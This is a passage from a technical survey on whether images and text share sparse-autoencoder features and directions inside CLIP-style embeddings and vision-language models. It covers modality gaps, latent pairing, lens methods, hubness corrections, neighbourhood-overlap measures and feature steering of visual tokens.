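These results all concern joint embeddings, and there are good reasons to expect different results inside a language model. CLIP is trained to place each picture closer to its own caption than to other captions. Adding the same vector $c$ to every caption changes the score of picture $v$ with caption $t$ from $v \cdot t$ to $v \cdot t + v \cdot c$. The extra term is the same for every caption, so the captions' ranking for that picture doesn't change. Ignoring normalisation, training on rankings therefore puts little pressure on the model to remove a constant offset between modalities, and an SAE will use latents to represent that offset. In a vision-language model, by contrast, the same layers add updates to both visual and text tokens.

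The SAEs also differ in their training data. An SAE trained on both images and text can learn separate latents for each, which an SAE trained only on text cannot do. *Multimodal Model Diffing for Feature Discovery and Control* (2026) adapts text SAEs to vision-language models, but uses only text tokens for its main comparisons. The stated reason is that learning to reconstruct visual tokens would rotate the latents further from their original directions, towards the adapter's output.

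Olson, Hinck and colleagues (2025) make the most direct claim of overlap inside a language model in *Probing the Representational Power of Sparse Autoencoders in Vision Models*. They trained a ReLU SAE on middle-layer activations of LLaVA 1.5 while it captioned images from ImageNet, a large set of photographs sorted into classes. For a class such as "clock", they asked the model "What is a clock?" without a picture and recorded the active latents. They then showed it a photograph of a clock, asked for a description without naming the class, and recorded the latents again. For nearly all the classes they examined, the top 1% of latents in the two cases overlapped considerably.

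This evidence is weaker than it sounds because the latents in the image condition came from the model's written answer, not from the visual tokens. The comparison is therefore between two English texts about clocks, and the answer to the photograph could contain the word "clock" even though the question did not. Olson and colleagues report no comparison between mismatched classes, such as a clock definition and a dog photograph, so some of the overlap may come from latents for descriptive prose in general. They rightly call the finding preliminary and qualitative.

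*Line of Sight* looked at latents that respond to the image tokens themselves, in the related model LLaVA-NeXT. Its SAEs, trained on both modalities, had about 32,000 latents, with an average of 5 active per token. For a small random sample of latents, human raters described what each one responded to in images and in text, and counted it as multimodal if the two descriptions matched. The paper calls the representations of the two modalities "quite disjoint", though the share of multimodal latents grew in deeper layers.

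A larger study is that of Liao, Yang and Wei (2026), in *When Structured Sparse Autoencoders Learn Consistent Concepts Across Modalities*. They trained TopK SAEs with $k = 256$ on the image and text tokens of Qwen2.5-VL-7B, an open vision-language model. Other models then summarised what each latent responded to in pictures and in captions, and judged whether the two summaries were consistent. The last column multiplies the two before it:

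| Layer | Interpretable latents with a meaning in both modalities | Share of those whose meanings are consistent | Consistent latents as a share of all interpretable ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 77% | 29% | 23% |
| 10 | 77% | 33% | 25% |
| 15 | 68% | 32% | 22% |
| 20 | 66% | 31% | 20% |

This is nearly the reverse of the pattern in joint embeddings. Most latents fire on both modalities, but about two thirds of these respond to different things in images and text. One latent, from a modified SAE that Liao and colleagues also trained, responded to pugs in pictures and to the word "umpire" in text. A Jaccard index would count it as shared whenever a pug photograph came with a sentence about baseball. A mismatched-caption control would expose the error, because such a latent contributes no more to the right caption than to a wrong one.

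The consistent share does not grow with depth here, unlike in *Line of Sight*. The two studies used different models, SAEs and judges, and the human sample was small, so it is unclear whether the share generally grows with depth.

Growing similarity between image and text vectors would not settle whether they activate the same features. In *Fitting Vision Adapters at Frontier Scales* (2026), which attaches an adapter to a very large frozen language model, the cosine similarity between the average image token and the average text token rose from 0.02 at the input to 0.46 at layer 12 and 0.91 at the last layer. Averaging keeps what all image tokens have in common and mostly removes what distinguishes a dog from a bridge. If the latents of a text SAE followed the same pattern, image and text tokens would increasingly share the latents that fire on almost everything, and an image's overlap with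 the wrong caption would rise as much as its overlap with the right one.

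## Whether the same concept has the same direction in images and text

A latent has only one decoder direction, so it can reconstruct "dog" accurately from both photographs and sentences only if the concept has the same direction in both. In *Same Concept, Different Directions*, Lee, Kwon and colleagues tested whether concepts meet this condition in the joint embeddings of CLIP and similar models. They found that the same concept has related but clearly different directions in images and text, and argue that this is a key reason SAEs use separate latents for the two modalities.

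### One code, two sets of directions

They model the embedding $x$ of an image and the embedding $y$ of its caption as

$$x = \Phi z = \sum_i z_i \phi_i, \qquad y = \Psi z = \sum_i z_i \psi_i.$$

Here $z_i$ is the strength of concept $i$, and the unit vectors $\phi_i$ and $\psi_i$ are its directions in images and in text. The code $z$ is the same in both formulas because the picture and the caption have the same content.

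In this model, the angle between $\phi_i$ and $\psi_i$ has no effect on sparsity. If a photograph contains eight concepts, the true L0 is 8 for both the photograph and its caption, whether the directions are 0, 60 or 90 degrees apart. An SAE that recovered both sets of directions perfectly would give the photograph and caption equal counts in all three cases.

It is a strong assumption that an image and its caption share the same code. A photograph of a dog also shows a lawn and a fence that the caption may leave out, so the photograph's true code probably has more non-zero entries than the caption's. Lee and colleagues use the shared-code assumption to prove that if matching embeddings have an average cosine similarity below 1, at least one concept must have different directions in the two modalities. But a caption that leaves out the lawn would lower the similarity even if every direction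 were identical, so the case for different directions depends on measurements.

### Measuring the distance between directions

Since the true directions are unknown, Lee and colleagues estimated them from SAE decoders. They trained one SAE on image embeddings and another on caption embeddings from COCO, each with 8,192 latents, of which 8 were active per input. To find latents for the same concept, they computed the correlation between every image latent and every text latent over matching pairs:

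$$c_{ij} = \mathrm{Corr}\big(\tilde z_i(x), \tilde z_j(y)\big),$$

where $\tilde z_i(x)$ is the value of image latent $i$ on the picture and $\tilde z_j(y)$ the value of text latent $j$ on the caption. Correlation subtracts each latent's average, so two latents that fire on nearly everything don't look like a match, as they can under the bridge score. For each pair they then computed the cosine distance between the decoder directions, $1 - \cos(\hat\phi_i, \hat\psi_j)$, which is 0 for identical directions and 1 for perpendicular ones.

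In all four models tested (CLIP, MetaCLIP, OpenCLIP and SigLIP2), more strongly correlated pairs tended to be closer together. But even pairs with a correlation of 0.8 or more had distances centred well above zero. Larger versions of the same models showed the same pattern. One CLIP pair responded to baseball in both pictures and captions, with a correlation of 0.67 and a distance of 0.42.

Correlated latents don't always stand for the same concept. An image latent for dogs could correlate with a text latent for leashes, and the distance between them would be unsurprising. To control for this, Lee and colleagues used 65 object categories that human annotators had marked in COCO. For each category, they separately picked the image latent and the text latent that best distinguished examples of the category from other examples. The mean distance between the two latents was 0.511, which corresponds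 to an angle of about 61 degrees. The directions are therefore related but far from identical, since two random directions in a space of several hundred dimensions are nearly always close to perpendicular.

Some of this distance could be noise from SAE training. To estimate how much, Lee and colleagues trained two SAEs per modality from different random starting points and compared pairs of latents with a correlation of at least 0.6:

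| Latents compared | Mean cosine distance |
|---|---|
| Image and image, from different runs | 0.168 |
| Text and text, from different runs | 0.170 |
| Image and text | 0.560 |
| Image and text, both in the most stable 10% | 0.34 |
| Image and text, both in the most stable 5% | 0.27 |

Random variation between runs is therefore too small to explain the gap between modalities. The distance falls by about half for the most stable latents, but only 4.2% of the pairs are in that group. Stable latents may give less noisy estimates. They may also represent common concepts whose directions really are closer, since Lee and colleagues suggest that training on matching pairs aligns frequent concepts more than rare ones. Either way, 0.56 is probably too high for the concepts that SAEs capture most reliably.

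Comparing runs also can't reveal an error that occurs in every run. These SAEs activated only 8 latents per embedding, and Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's experiments suggest that too low an L0 makes an SAE mix concepts that tend to occur together. Photographs of dogs often contain grass, while captions may more often mention what the dog is doing. An image SAE could then learn a mixture of "dog" and "grass" in every run, and a text SAE a mixture of "dog" and "running". The two learned directions would differ even if the true directions for "dog" were the same. Repeating the measurement with 32 or 64 active latents would show how much the low L0 affects the comparison.

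### Why an SAE splits a concept

A two-dimensional example shows how different directions lead to separate latents. Suppose there is one concept, with strength 1, whose direction is $\phi = (1, 0)$ in images and $\psi = (0.6, 0.8)$ in text. Their cosine similarity is 0.6. The table shows four possible dictionaries:

| Dictionary | Latent directions | Active latents, image and text | Shared latents | Squared error, image and text |
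|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate | (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8) | 1 and 1 | 0 | 0 and 0 |
| Merged | (0.89, 0.45) | 1 and 1 | 1 | 0.20 and 0.20 |
| Text only | (0.6, 0.8) | 1 and 1 | 1 | 0.64 and 0 |
| Shared plus remainder | (1, 0) and (0, 1) | 1 and 2 | 1 | 0 and 0 |

The separate dictionary reconstructs both inputs perfectly, using one latent for each. The merged latent points halfway between the two directions and reconstructs both inputs as (0.8, 0.4), which loses a fifth of the squared length. Training on reconstruction alone therefore favours separate latents, because the loss does not depend on whether the image and the text use the same latent.

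Lee and colleagues prove more generally that, with $n$ concepts and at least $2n$ latents, giving every image and text direction its own latent minimises the reconstruction loss. With fewer than $2n$ latents, some directions must share, and the best grouping depends on how well one direction can represent the whole group. If concepts are equally strong, directions at small angles to each other tend to share a latent, whatever they mean. For example, if the image direction for "dog" is closer to the image direction for "wolf" than to the text direction for "dog", a small SAE may merge the two image directions and leave the text direction separate. A smaller SAE can therefore produce more shared latents without matching concepts any better.

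A penalty can force the two modalities to use the same latent, but in this model the SAE then has to merge the directions. If $\rho$ is the cosine similarity between them, merging costs each modality

$$\frac{1-\rho}{2}\,\mathbb{E}[z^2].$$

At the average similarity measured for the 65 categories, about 0.49, that is a quarter of the concept's squared length. Lee and colleagues also calculate how strong a penalty must be before merging lowers the total loss. In the example, the threshold is 0.5 for their version of the penalty used by Dhimoïla and colleagues, which rewards similar codes, and about 0.54 for the group-sparse penalty of Kaushik and colleagues. Above a weight of about 1.26, the group-sparse penalty on an active latent outweighs the gain in reconstruction, so the best solution is to switch the concept off.

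The "shared plus remainder" dictionary avoids this trade-off. It keeps the image direction as a shared latent and adds a second latent for the part of the text direction perpendicular to it, so the text becomes 0.6 times the shared latent plus 0.8 times the new one. Kaushik and colleagues' theorem about split dictionaries depends on this construction, while Lee and colleagues' proofs exclude it because they assume only one active latent per input. The dictionary also complicates the sparsity test, because it reconstructs perfectly and shares a latent, yet it is the only one of the four in which the image and the text have different L0.

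If the difference between image and text directions is much the same for all concepts, a few extra latents could cover it for the whole embedding, instead of one for every concept. Dhimoïla and colleagues describe a similar arrangement in their modified SAE, where a handful of very strong single-modality latents act as near-constant offsets and the shared latents are roughly perpendicular to them. But the difference is not just a constant, because removing all the single-modality latents made the image and text distributions overlap far better than shifting their averages together did. One could test how much of the distance Lee and colleagues measured is common to all concepts by subtracting the average difference between paired directions and measuring the distance again.

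### Pairing latents after training

Lee and colleagues propose training separate SAEs for images and text and matching their latents afterwards. They use the Hungarian algorithm to find the one-to-one pairing of image and text latents with the highest total correlation, then renumber the text latents to match. Renumbering changes neither the directions nor the reconstructions.

The experiment compared this method with shared SAEs on CLIP embeddings. Every SAE had 32 active latents per input, and all methods had the same total number of parameters. Recall is the share of COCO queries whose correct match ranked first when sparse codes were compared. The last column gives the accuracy of classifying ImageNet images by comparing their sparse codes with those of the class names.

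| Method | Reconstruction error | Recall, image to text | Recall, text to image | ImageNet accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared SAE | 0.090 | 6.1% | 3.4% | 15.7% |
| Shared SAE, similar-code penalty | 0.091 | 4.7% | 2.7% | 13.0% |
| Shared SAE, group-sparse penalty | 0.105 | 7.1% | 4.3% | 26.6% |
| Separate SAEs, unpaired | 0.089 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.1% |
| Separate SAEs, paired | 0.089 | 16.0% | 11.4% | 25.1% |

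The last two rows contain the same latents in a different order. Before pairing, the codes are as sparse and as accurate as any in the table, but comparing them across modalities is useless because the latents are numbered arbitrarily. Renumbering alone raises recall from zero to the highest value in the table. Image and text codes can therefore share a good deal of structure even when their overlap is low.

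Pairing's advantage is less clear elsewhere. On the large OpenCLIP model, image-to-text recall was 27.4% with pairing and 26.5% with an ordinary shared SAE. On ImageNet, pairing scored 42.4%, compared with 50.9% for the shared SAE and 53.9% with the group-sparse penalty. With 64 active latents on the smaller CLIP model, the group-sparse penalty was slightly ahead on image-to-text recall and far ahead on ImageNet.

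One-to-one pairing may also be too strict. In a separate comparison with a single run per method, it reached an image-to-text recall of 18.7%, while a rotation that can mix latents reached 25.5%. This suggests that a concept often corresponds to several latents in at least one modality. The results for the 65 object categories also suggest this, because the latent that best detected a category in images was paired with the one that best detected it in captions for only 29 categories. This is better than the shared SAE, which used the same latent for both in 16 categories, but some of the distances behind the 0.511 average may still come from imperfect matches.

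### Training latents to agree

The penalties that Lee and colleagues criticise did better in the original papers. With the group-sparse penalty and shared masking, Kaushik and colleagues more than doubled the number of SigLIP2 latents active on both images and text, from 3,206 to 6,972. The match between modalities improved only modestly, with ImageNet accuracy rising from 45.1% to 48.1%. In one set of CLIP experiments, raising the number of active latents per input from 16 to 64 increased ImageNet accuracy from 31% to 40%, so the sparser codes were less aligned.

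Dhimoïla and colleagues assume that a shared concept should have the same average squared activation in both modalities. Their penalty increased the reconstruction error, as Lee and colleagues predict, but by less than 5% on five of the six models. On the smaller CLIP model, the error rose from 0.141 to 0.163. The penalty's weight was only about 0.0001, so it probably works mostly by choosing between dictionaries that reconstruct about equally well, rather than by merging very different directions.

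Lee and colleagues also didn't test either method in full. They added the penalties to an ordinary TopK SAE instead of Dhimoïla and colleagues' SAE, which selects latents one at a time, and they left out Kaushik and colleagues' masking. Their results show only that these penalties can be a poor way to align a TopK SAE, so other ways of training for agreement may still work.

Another option is to share the latents but not their directions. *SPARC* (Nasiri-Sarvi, Rivaz and Hosseini, 2025) uses a separate encoder and decoder for each of three inputs: CLIP's image embeddings, CLIP's text embeddings, and embeddings from DINO, a vision-only model. For each example, it adds up the three encoders' outputs to choose which $k$ latents to activate in all three codes. *SAVERA* (2026), which connects frozen vision and language models, also has separate decoders but uses one encoder for all inputs.

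To test whether a latent meant the same thing in each model, Nasiri-Sarvi and colleagues compared the object labels of the 50 examples that activated it most strongly in each one. The average overlap was 0.80 when the models selected latents jointly, against 0.26 when each selected its own. Part of this increase results from the design, because the image helps determine which latents its caption can activate. With joint selection, the share of variance explained fell from 0.73 to 0.66 for CLIP images and from 0.87 to 0.73 for CLIP text, but rose from 0.07 to 0.69 for DINO. Images and text can use the same latents in this design whatever the angle between the corresponding directions.

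Liao and colleagues applied a structured penalty to the visual tokens inside Qwen2.5-VL-7B. They grouped neighbouring patches that attend to each other, then trained the SAE to make each latent concentrate on one group and the patches in a group share a small set of latents. The number of active latents fell from 256 to between 180 and 215, while the SAE still explained over 99% of the variance. Among latents with a meaning in both modalities, the share with consistent meanings rose at every layer, for example from 33% to 37% at layer 10. But the share of latents with a meaning in both fell from 77% to 48% at that layer, so consistent latents fell from 25% to 18% of all interpretable latents.

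### Directions inside a language model

All of these experiments except Liao and colleagues', which compares meanings rather than directions, study joint embeddings, where one vector summarises a whole picture or caption. Lee and colleagues leave models such as LLaVA to future work. In those models, the angles between a concept's image and text directions could be smaller, because visual and text tokens pass through the same layers, or larger, because no training objective directly pulls matching vectors together.

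Repeating the measurement in the frozen Gemma model would require a second SAE trained on visual tokens, because a text SAE only estimates text directions. It would also require a different way to pair latents, because a caption doesn't have a word for each of the 256 visual tokens. One could correlate each visual latent's highest value over the image with each text latent's highest value over the caption.

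A text SAE alone offers indirect evidence of whether the directions match. In the two-dimensional example, the text latent fires on the image vector but leaves 64% of the vector's squared length unexplained. A larger dictionary could cover the remainder with other text latents, which would raise L0. Different directions should therefore lead to higher error, more active latents or both, which fits what Venhoff and colleagues saw in Gemma's early layers. But long vectors have the same effects, so the fall in error and L0 near layer 18 doesn't show that the directions converge there.

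*Representations of Text and Images Align From Layer One* (2026) tests directions inside a language model without an SAE. It takes the vector for a word such as "Jupiter" at one layer of Gemma 3 4B, then adjusts an image until its representation at that layer aligns with the vector. If an independent model recognises Jupiter in the image, the text direction must carry visual information about the planet. The paper concludes that images and text align from the first layer, and treats its results as a lower bound because an image may be unrecognisable only because the optimisation failed. However, the text and image directions don't have to be identical to produce a recognisable image, and even directions 60 degrees apart might be close enough. Gemma 3 was also trained on images, so its early alignment doesn't imply the same for a frozen text model with an adapter.

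## Comparing visual tokens with the nearest text representations

Researchers can also interpret a visual token without an SAE by comparing it with vectors that the language model produces for known words. This avoids the SAE's thresholds and automatically written labels, but the result depends on which text vectors they collect and how they measure closeness.

### Three lenses

Krojer and colleagues describe these methods, known as lenses, with one recipe. Every candidate word has a vector, the lens scores the visual token against each of them, and the words with the highest scores serve as its description. The lenses differ in where the vectors come from:

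| Lens | Text vectors | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Embedding lens | Input embeddings of the vocabulary | Cosine similarity |
| Logit lens | Rows of the final matrix that scores next words | Inner product |
| LatentLens | Vectors of words inside real phrases, from several layers | Cosine similarity |

The logit lens gives the words the model would predict next if it stopped at a given layer, which may not describe the patch. For one visual token in a picture of printed text, LatentLens returned "couch", while the logit lens returned "es" and "potato", which could both follow "couch".

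LatentLens works as follows:

1. Run 2.99 million short descriptions of image regions through the language model. At eight layers, store the vectors of the words in context, with at most 20 per vocabulary token at each layer.
2. Take a visual token from any layer and compute its cosine similarity with every stored vector from all eight layers.
3. Keep the five nearest vectors and look up the words they came from.
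4. Show GPT-5 the image, with a red box around the patch and its eight neighbours, and ask whether each word fits.

A word fits if it names something visible in the box, an idea related to it, or something elsewhere in the image. A visual token counts as interpretable if at least one of the five words fits.

### How many visual tokens are interpretable

Krojer and colleagues trained nine models by pairing three frozen language models (OLMo-7B, Qwen2-7B and LLaMA3-8B) with three frozen image encoders, and added six publicly available vision-language models. For each model they trained, they judged 100 patches from 100 images at nine layers. Averaged over all 15 models and all layers studied, 68% of visual tokens were interpretable with LatentLens, 32% with the embedding lens and 24% with the logit lens.

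The researchers labelled 1,020 cases themselves to check GPT-5's judgments. Its labels matched theirs in 84.4% of cases. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement and equals 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.68.

The nine trained models used a three-layer network as the adapter, which might have been flexible enough to learn to imitate words. For OLMo with CLIP, Krojer and colleagues replaced it with a single linear layer, and the share of interpretable visual tokens barely changed, from 72.3% to 72.1%. On average, 2.1 of the five nearest words stayed the same, compared with 2.5 when only the random seed changed. A linear adapter is therefore enough to produce interpretable visual tokens, which makes the finding relevant to Venhoff and colleagues' model, since it also uses one.

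The 68% needs a baseline, because one loosely related word is enough for a visual token to count as interpretable. After 100 training steps, about 12% of the visual tokens in the OLMo and CLIP model were already interpretable. With an adapter trained to answer only "top" or "bottom" to questions about where an object was, 38% still counted, because of generic words such as "upper", "background" and "outside". The captioning models are clearly above both figures, but the score does not measure how often the words identify the actual object.

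A stricter test gives much lower match rates. *What Do Visual Tokens Really Encode?* used the embedding lens and required an object's annotated name to be among the five nearest words. About 2% of the visual tokens inside the object's bounding box passed at the input, rising to about 10% after layer 7. The rates are lower partly because the embedding lens is weaker and partly because the test did not accept related words, such as "fur" for a dog.

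The same paper reports that only about 60% of visual tokens carry information specific to the image. The rest are nearly identical from image to image. Removing the largest group of these, about 30% of all tokens, raised the average benchmark score of LLaVA-1.5-7B from 52.7 to 53.7. Averaging LatentLens scores or L0 over all visual tokens therefore mixes image-specific tokens with ones that barely change between images.

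### Hub neighbours

Nearest-neighbour searches in high-dimensional spaces have a known weakness called hubness. *A Hub of Short Rows Inflates Intrinsic Dimension Estimation of Token Embeddings* (2026) describes it as the tendency of a few points near the centre of the data to appear among the nearest neighbours of many others.

In November 2026, Krojer and colleagues added an update to their paper that traces some of its worst results to such hubs. Interpretability had dropped sharply at some layers of Qwen2-VL-7B, Qwen2.5-VL-32B and LLaVA-NeXT-34B. In these models, a few text vectors had become the nearest neighbour of most visual tokens, whatever the image showed. The remedy was to standardise every coordinate $i$ separately for visual tokens $h$ and text vectors $r$ before computing the cosine:

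$$\tilde h_i = \frac{h_i - \mu_i^{\text{img}}}{\sigma_i^{\text{img}}}, \qquad \tilde r_i = \frac{r_i - \mu_i^{\text{txt}}}{\sigma_i^{\text{txt}}}.$$

The z-scoring correction uses means $\mu$ and standard deviations $\sigma$ from separate inputs. With this correction, interpretability stayed at roughly 50% to 80% across all layers of the three models.

An example with made-up vectors shows how a hub arises. Suppose that the visual tokens for a dog and a bridge are (10, 2, 0) and (10, 0, 2), so they share a large first coordinate. The text vectors are (1, 3, 0) for "dog", (1, 0, 3) for "bridge" and (3, 0.5, 0.5) for "the". These are the cosine similarities with the dog's visual token:

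| Text vector | Original vectors | After subtracting each side's mean |
|---|---|---|
| "dog" | 0.50 | 0.93 |
| "bridge" | 0.31 | −0.93 |
| "the" | 0.99 | 0 |

Before the correction, "the" is the nearest neighbour of both visual tokens. Subtracting the means is enough to fix this here. Dividing by the standard deviations also stops a few coordinates with a wide spread from dominating the cosine.

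The corrected cosine compares how a visual token differs from the average visual token with how a word differs from the average word, so the differences can match even if the original vectors are far apart. A text SAE receives the original vector, including the part that visual tokens share, so it could fit a token badly even when the corrected LatentLens gives the right word.

Feucht, Krojer and colleagues (2026) had a similar problem in *Using OCR Heads to Verbalize Image Semantics* when they applied LatentLens to four vision-language models. Some of the nearest neighbours in the middle layers of Qwen3-VL-8B were blank tokens, so they searched for 32 neighbours and kept the first five that contained words.

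Their own lens starts from the attention heads that a model needs to read printed words in an image. They multiply each head's output and value matrices, sum the products into one matrix $L$, and apply the logit lens to $Lh$ instead of $h$. On LLaVA-NeXT-34B, this lens raised the share of interpretable tokens by 40.5 percentage points over the uncorrected LatentLens. On the other three models, it did about as well as LatentLens or better. It also gave sensible words at layer 0, where the plain logit lens gives mostly noise. Two different corrections recover readable content from LLaVA-NeXT-34B, so its original low score reflects a fault in the measurement more than a lack of language-like content in the visual tokens.

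### Early visual tokens and middle-layer text

Venhoff and colleagues' curves converge near layer 18 of 26, whereas LatentLens finds readable visual tokens at the input. During training, visual tokens also become readable in the early layers first, which is evidence against a late convergence. In the OLMo and CLIP model, 67% of visual tokens in layers 0 and 1 were interpretable after 1,000 training steps, compared with 17% in deeper layers. By step 6,000, both figures were about 75%.

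One possible explanation is that a visual token's nearest text vectors often come from a different layer. With OLMo-7B and the SigLIP encoder, most neighbours of a visual token at layer 0 come from layer 8. With Qwen2-7B and SigLIP, they come from layer 16 regardless of the visual token's own layer. All six public models show a similar jump to a later layer at the input, though in Qwen2-VL-7B it reaches only layer 4. Krojer and colleagues attribute the jump to the encoder and adapter, which produce vectors that already resemble words in context, and to how little the visual tokens then change from layer to layer.

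*What Do Visual Tokens Really Encode?* supports this with a different experiment, training versions of LLaVA-1.5-7B in which visual tokens skip the early layers and enter at a later one. Entry at layer 5 gave an average benchmark score of 53.3, slightly above the standard model's 52.7, and entry at layer 10 gave 51.3. The early layers evidently do little useful processing of visual tokens in that model.

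A text SAE for an early layer may therefore poorly fit visual tokens that already carry language-like content. This is an inference from experiments on different models. Applying a middle-layer SAE to early visual tokens would test it directly.

In the frozen Gemma model, that would mean taking visual tokens at layer $\ell$, rescaling them to the typical length of text vectors at layer $m$, and encoding them with the SAE for layer $m$. Repeating this for every pair of layers would give the L0 and the fraction of variance unexplained for each pair. If the inference is right, early visual tokens should fit best at some $m$ well above $\ell$, while text tokens should fit best at $m = \ell$. If early visual tokens fit poorly at every $m$, Venhoff and colleagues are right that they are misaligned. The text labels of the active latents would also need checking, since a good fit could come from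 content that all visual tokens share.

The layer mismatch probably isn't the whole explanation. Layers 8 to 16 of Krojer and colleagues' language models correspond to roughly layers 7 to 15 of Gemma's 26. If visual tokens resemble text from those layers, the same-layer SAE should start to fit them there, not at layer 18. This estimate is rough because LatentLens stores vectors from only eight layers. Vector length is a good candidate for another cause, since an SAE's L0 and squared error both rise with it, while cosine similarity ignores it.

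Finding a near neighbour is also a much easier test to pass than reconstruction. At layer 16 of two models with CLIP encoders, the similarities between visual tokens and their closest text vectors formed two clusters, one around 0.15 to 0.2 and the other around 0.35 to 0.4. At a cosine similarity of 0.4, the best rescaled copy of the text vector accounts for only $0.4^2$, or 16%, of the visual token's squared length, while a text SAE has to reconstruct the remaining 84% as well.

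### The two LLaMA results

The disagreement is sharpest for LLaMA. In Krojer and colleagues' experiment, 62% of visual tokens in LLaMA3-8B were interpretable with the SigLIP encoder and 77% with DINOv2, an encoder trained on images alone. Kravets and colleagues, who ran the sparsity test on LLaMA-3.1-8B-Instruct, found no natural convergence at any depth. The setups differ in several ways:

| | Krojer and colleagues | Kravets and colleagues |
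|---|---|---|
| Language model | LLaMA3-8B | LLaMA-3.1-8B-Instruct |
| Image encoders | CLIP, SigLIP, DINOv2 | CLIP, I-JEPA, DINOv2 |
| Adapter | Three-layer network | Linear |
| Training data | Detailed captions, averaging 167 words | 595,000 image-text pairs, then 665,000 instruction examples |
| Text compared with | Word vectors from eight layers | SAE latents from the same layer |
| Effect of vector length | None | Can raise both L0 and error |
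| Requirement | One fitting word out of five | Low error and few active latents |

The adapter is probably not the cause, although Krojer and colleagues tested a linear adapter only with OLMo. Vector length matters more here than in most models. The longest visual tokens in their LLaMA3 and Qwen2 models sometimes had vector lengths above 100,000, compared with a maximum of about 1,000 in OLMo. Vectors that long would greatly inflate an SAE's L0. Settling the question would require running both measures on the same LLaMA model and visual tokens, with and without rescaling.

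### Comparing neighbourhoods between whole spaces

A related measure compares two representation spaces without placing an image vector next to a text vector. Take $n$ images with captions. For image $i$, find its $k$ nearest images in the vision model's space. For caption $i$, find its $k$ nearest captions in the language model's space. Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, define the overlap as

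$$s_i = \frac{|\mathcal{N}_k^{\text{img}}(i) \cap \mathcal{N}_k^{\text{txt}}(i)|}{k}$$

and average it over all pairs. If the three nearest images are numbers 4, 7 and 9 and the three nearest captions are numbers 4, 7 and 12, the overlap is 2/3. For unrelated spaces it is about $k/n$. Rotating one space leaves the overlap unchanged, so it can be perfect even if no image vector lies near any text vector.

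Researchers use this measure to test the Platonic representation hypothesis, which holds that models trained on different kinds of data converge on a shared picture of the world. The result depends heavily on the size of the collection searched. For the vision model DINOv2 and the language model OpenLLaMA, with $k = 10$, Koepke and colleagues found an overlap of 0.135 among 1,024 image-caption pairs, compared with 0.01 expected by chance. Among 15 million pairs, the overlap fell to 0.008, while the overlap between models of the same modality stayed stable. The vision and language models share broad categories but not finer distinctions. In a small collection, the nearest neighbour in both models may be the only other car, whereas in a large one it may be a car in the same pose for the vision model and a caption about the same make for the language model.

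Scores also need correcting for model size. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) compared them with scores from randomly permuted data. After this correction, most of the apparent convergence in global measures disappeared, but the overlap of local neighbourhoods between modalities remained. *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) reports that calibration changed the trend for the LLaMA-1 models from 0.68 to −0.85.

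In *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure*, Bangachev, Bresler and Polyanskiy (2026) applied this measure to SAEs. They computed 30 representations of COCO images and captions with vision, text and joint image-text models and trained a separate TopK SAE on each. They compared the neighbourhood overlap of the original vectors with that of the sparse codes, averaged over ten random samples of 1,000 pairs with $k = 10$. The sparse codes usually had the higher overlap, especially between models of different modalities. The few exceptions were weak and mostly involved two models of the same modality.

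L0 was set to 32 for text models, 64 for joint models and 128 for vision models, on the reasoning that an image contains more information than a one-sentence caption. Codes can therefore agree better across modalities even when images have four times as many active latents as text, so this kind of shared structure does not require similar sparsity.

To check that the codes themselves were related, Bangachev and colleagues matched the latents of each pair of SAEs as well as possible and measured the correlation. They then repeated the matching with the examples shuffled. The real correlation was thousands of standard deviations above the shuffled average. This rules out independence but reveals little about how strong the relation is, because even a weak relation is easy to detect in a large dataset.

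Part of the gain may come from removing what all inputs have in common. Bangachev and colleagues discarded latents that fire on more than 10% of inputs, and they found that just subtracting the mean from the original vectors increased the overlap for every pair of models. Comparing sparse codes with centred vectors would show how much the SAE adds. Bangachev and colleagues also used samples of only 1,000 pairs, about the size of the collection in which Koepke and colleagues found mostly coarse agreement.

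### Whether the model uses the content

A visual token's nearness to a text representation cannot show that the language model uses the content they share. The token may lie close to the vector for "clocks" while the later layers use some other part of it, or none of it. Krojer and colleagues say they have not studied how the LatentLens descriptions affect the model's output. They tried removing either interpretable or uninterpretable visual tokens to see which mattered more for captions, but considered the results too preliminary to report.

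The caption scores suggest that a model can have interpretable visual tokens without using them well. Models with the DINOv2 encoder had about as many interpretable visual tokens as the others, yet their captions averaged 4.4 out of 10, against 6.8 for CLIP and SigLIP.

In *Encoded but Unused*, Veikherman, Ventura and colleagues (2026) studied this gap in questions about an object's colour, material or shape. They applied the logit lens to the visual tokens at every layer and recorded how highly the correct word ranked against alternatives, for example "red" against other colours for a traffic light. A simple classifier then used these ranks to decide whether the visual tokens contained the evidence needed to answer. They estimated that the evidence was present in 84.4% of LLaVA-1.6-7B's errors and 70.0% of Qwen2.5-VL-7B's, or at least 77.5% and 61.0% after allowing for the classifier's mistakes.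 Increasing the model's attention to the object corrected errors twice as often when the classifier had detected the evidence as when it had not.

Editing a visual token can test whether its content affects the model's output, which measuring its nearness to text representations cannot. Feucht and colleagues used an approximate inverse of their matrix $L$ to turn a word into a direction in the model's activation space. At every layer and image position, they removed the component along one word's direction and added a scaled-up component along another's. After they replaced "ant" with "iPod", Qwen3-VL-2B described a reddish-brown iPod resting on a green plant stem. The edited directions therefore influence how the model describes the image, but Qwen3-VL had trained on images, so its language model may have adapted to them.

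## Training visual tokens to fit language features, and steering them

Kravets and colleagues developed VISTA, a training method that penalises the adapter for producing visual tokens that a text SAE reconstructs badly. They then added or subtracted text-SAE directions in the visual tokens at chosen places in the image and checked whether the model's description changed accordingly.

They first repeated Venhoff and colleagues' measurements, without the penalty, on nine pairings of a language model with an image encoder. The language models were the instruction-tuned versions of Gemma-2-2B, Gemma-2-9B and LLaMA-3.1-8B. The image encoders were CLIP, DINOv2 and I-JEPA, which learns by predicting the representations of hidden parts of an image. A linear adapter again connected each frozen pair, and training followed the same two stages.

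### Late convergence in Gemma but not in LLaMA

In both Gemma models, visual tokens again approached the values for text only towards the end of the network. In LLaMA, they stayed dense and poorly reconstructed, with a low match rate, at every layer. Kravets and colleagues conclude that late convergence is not universal and that LLaMA's internal space is harder for an adapter to reach.

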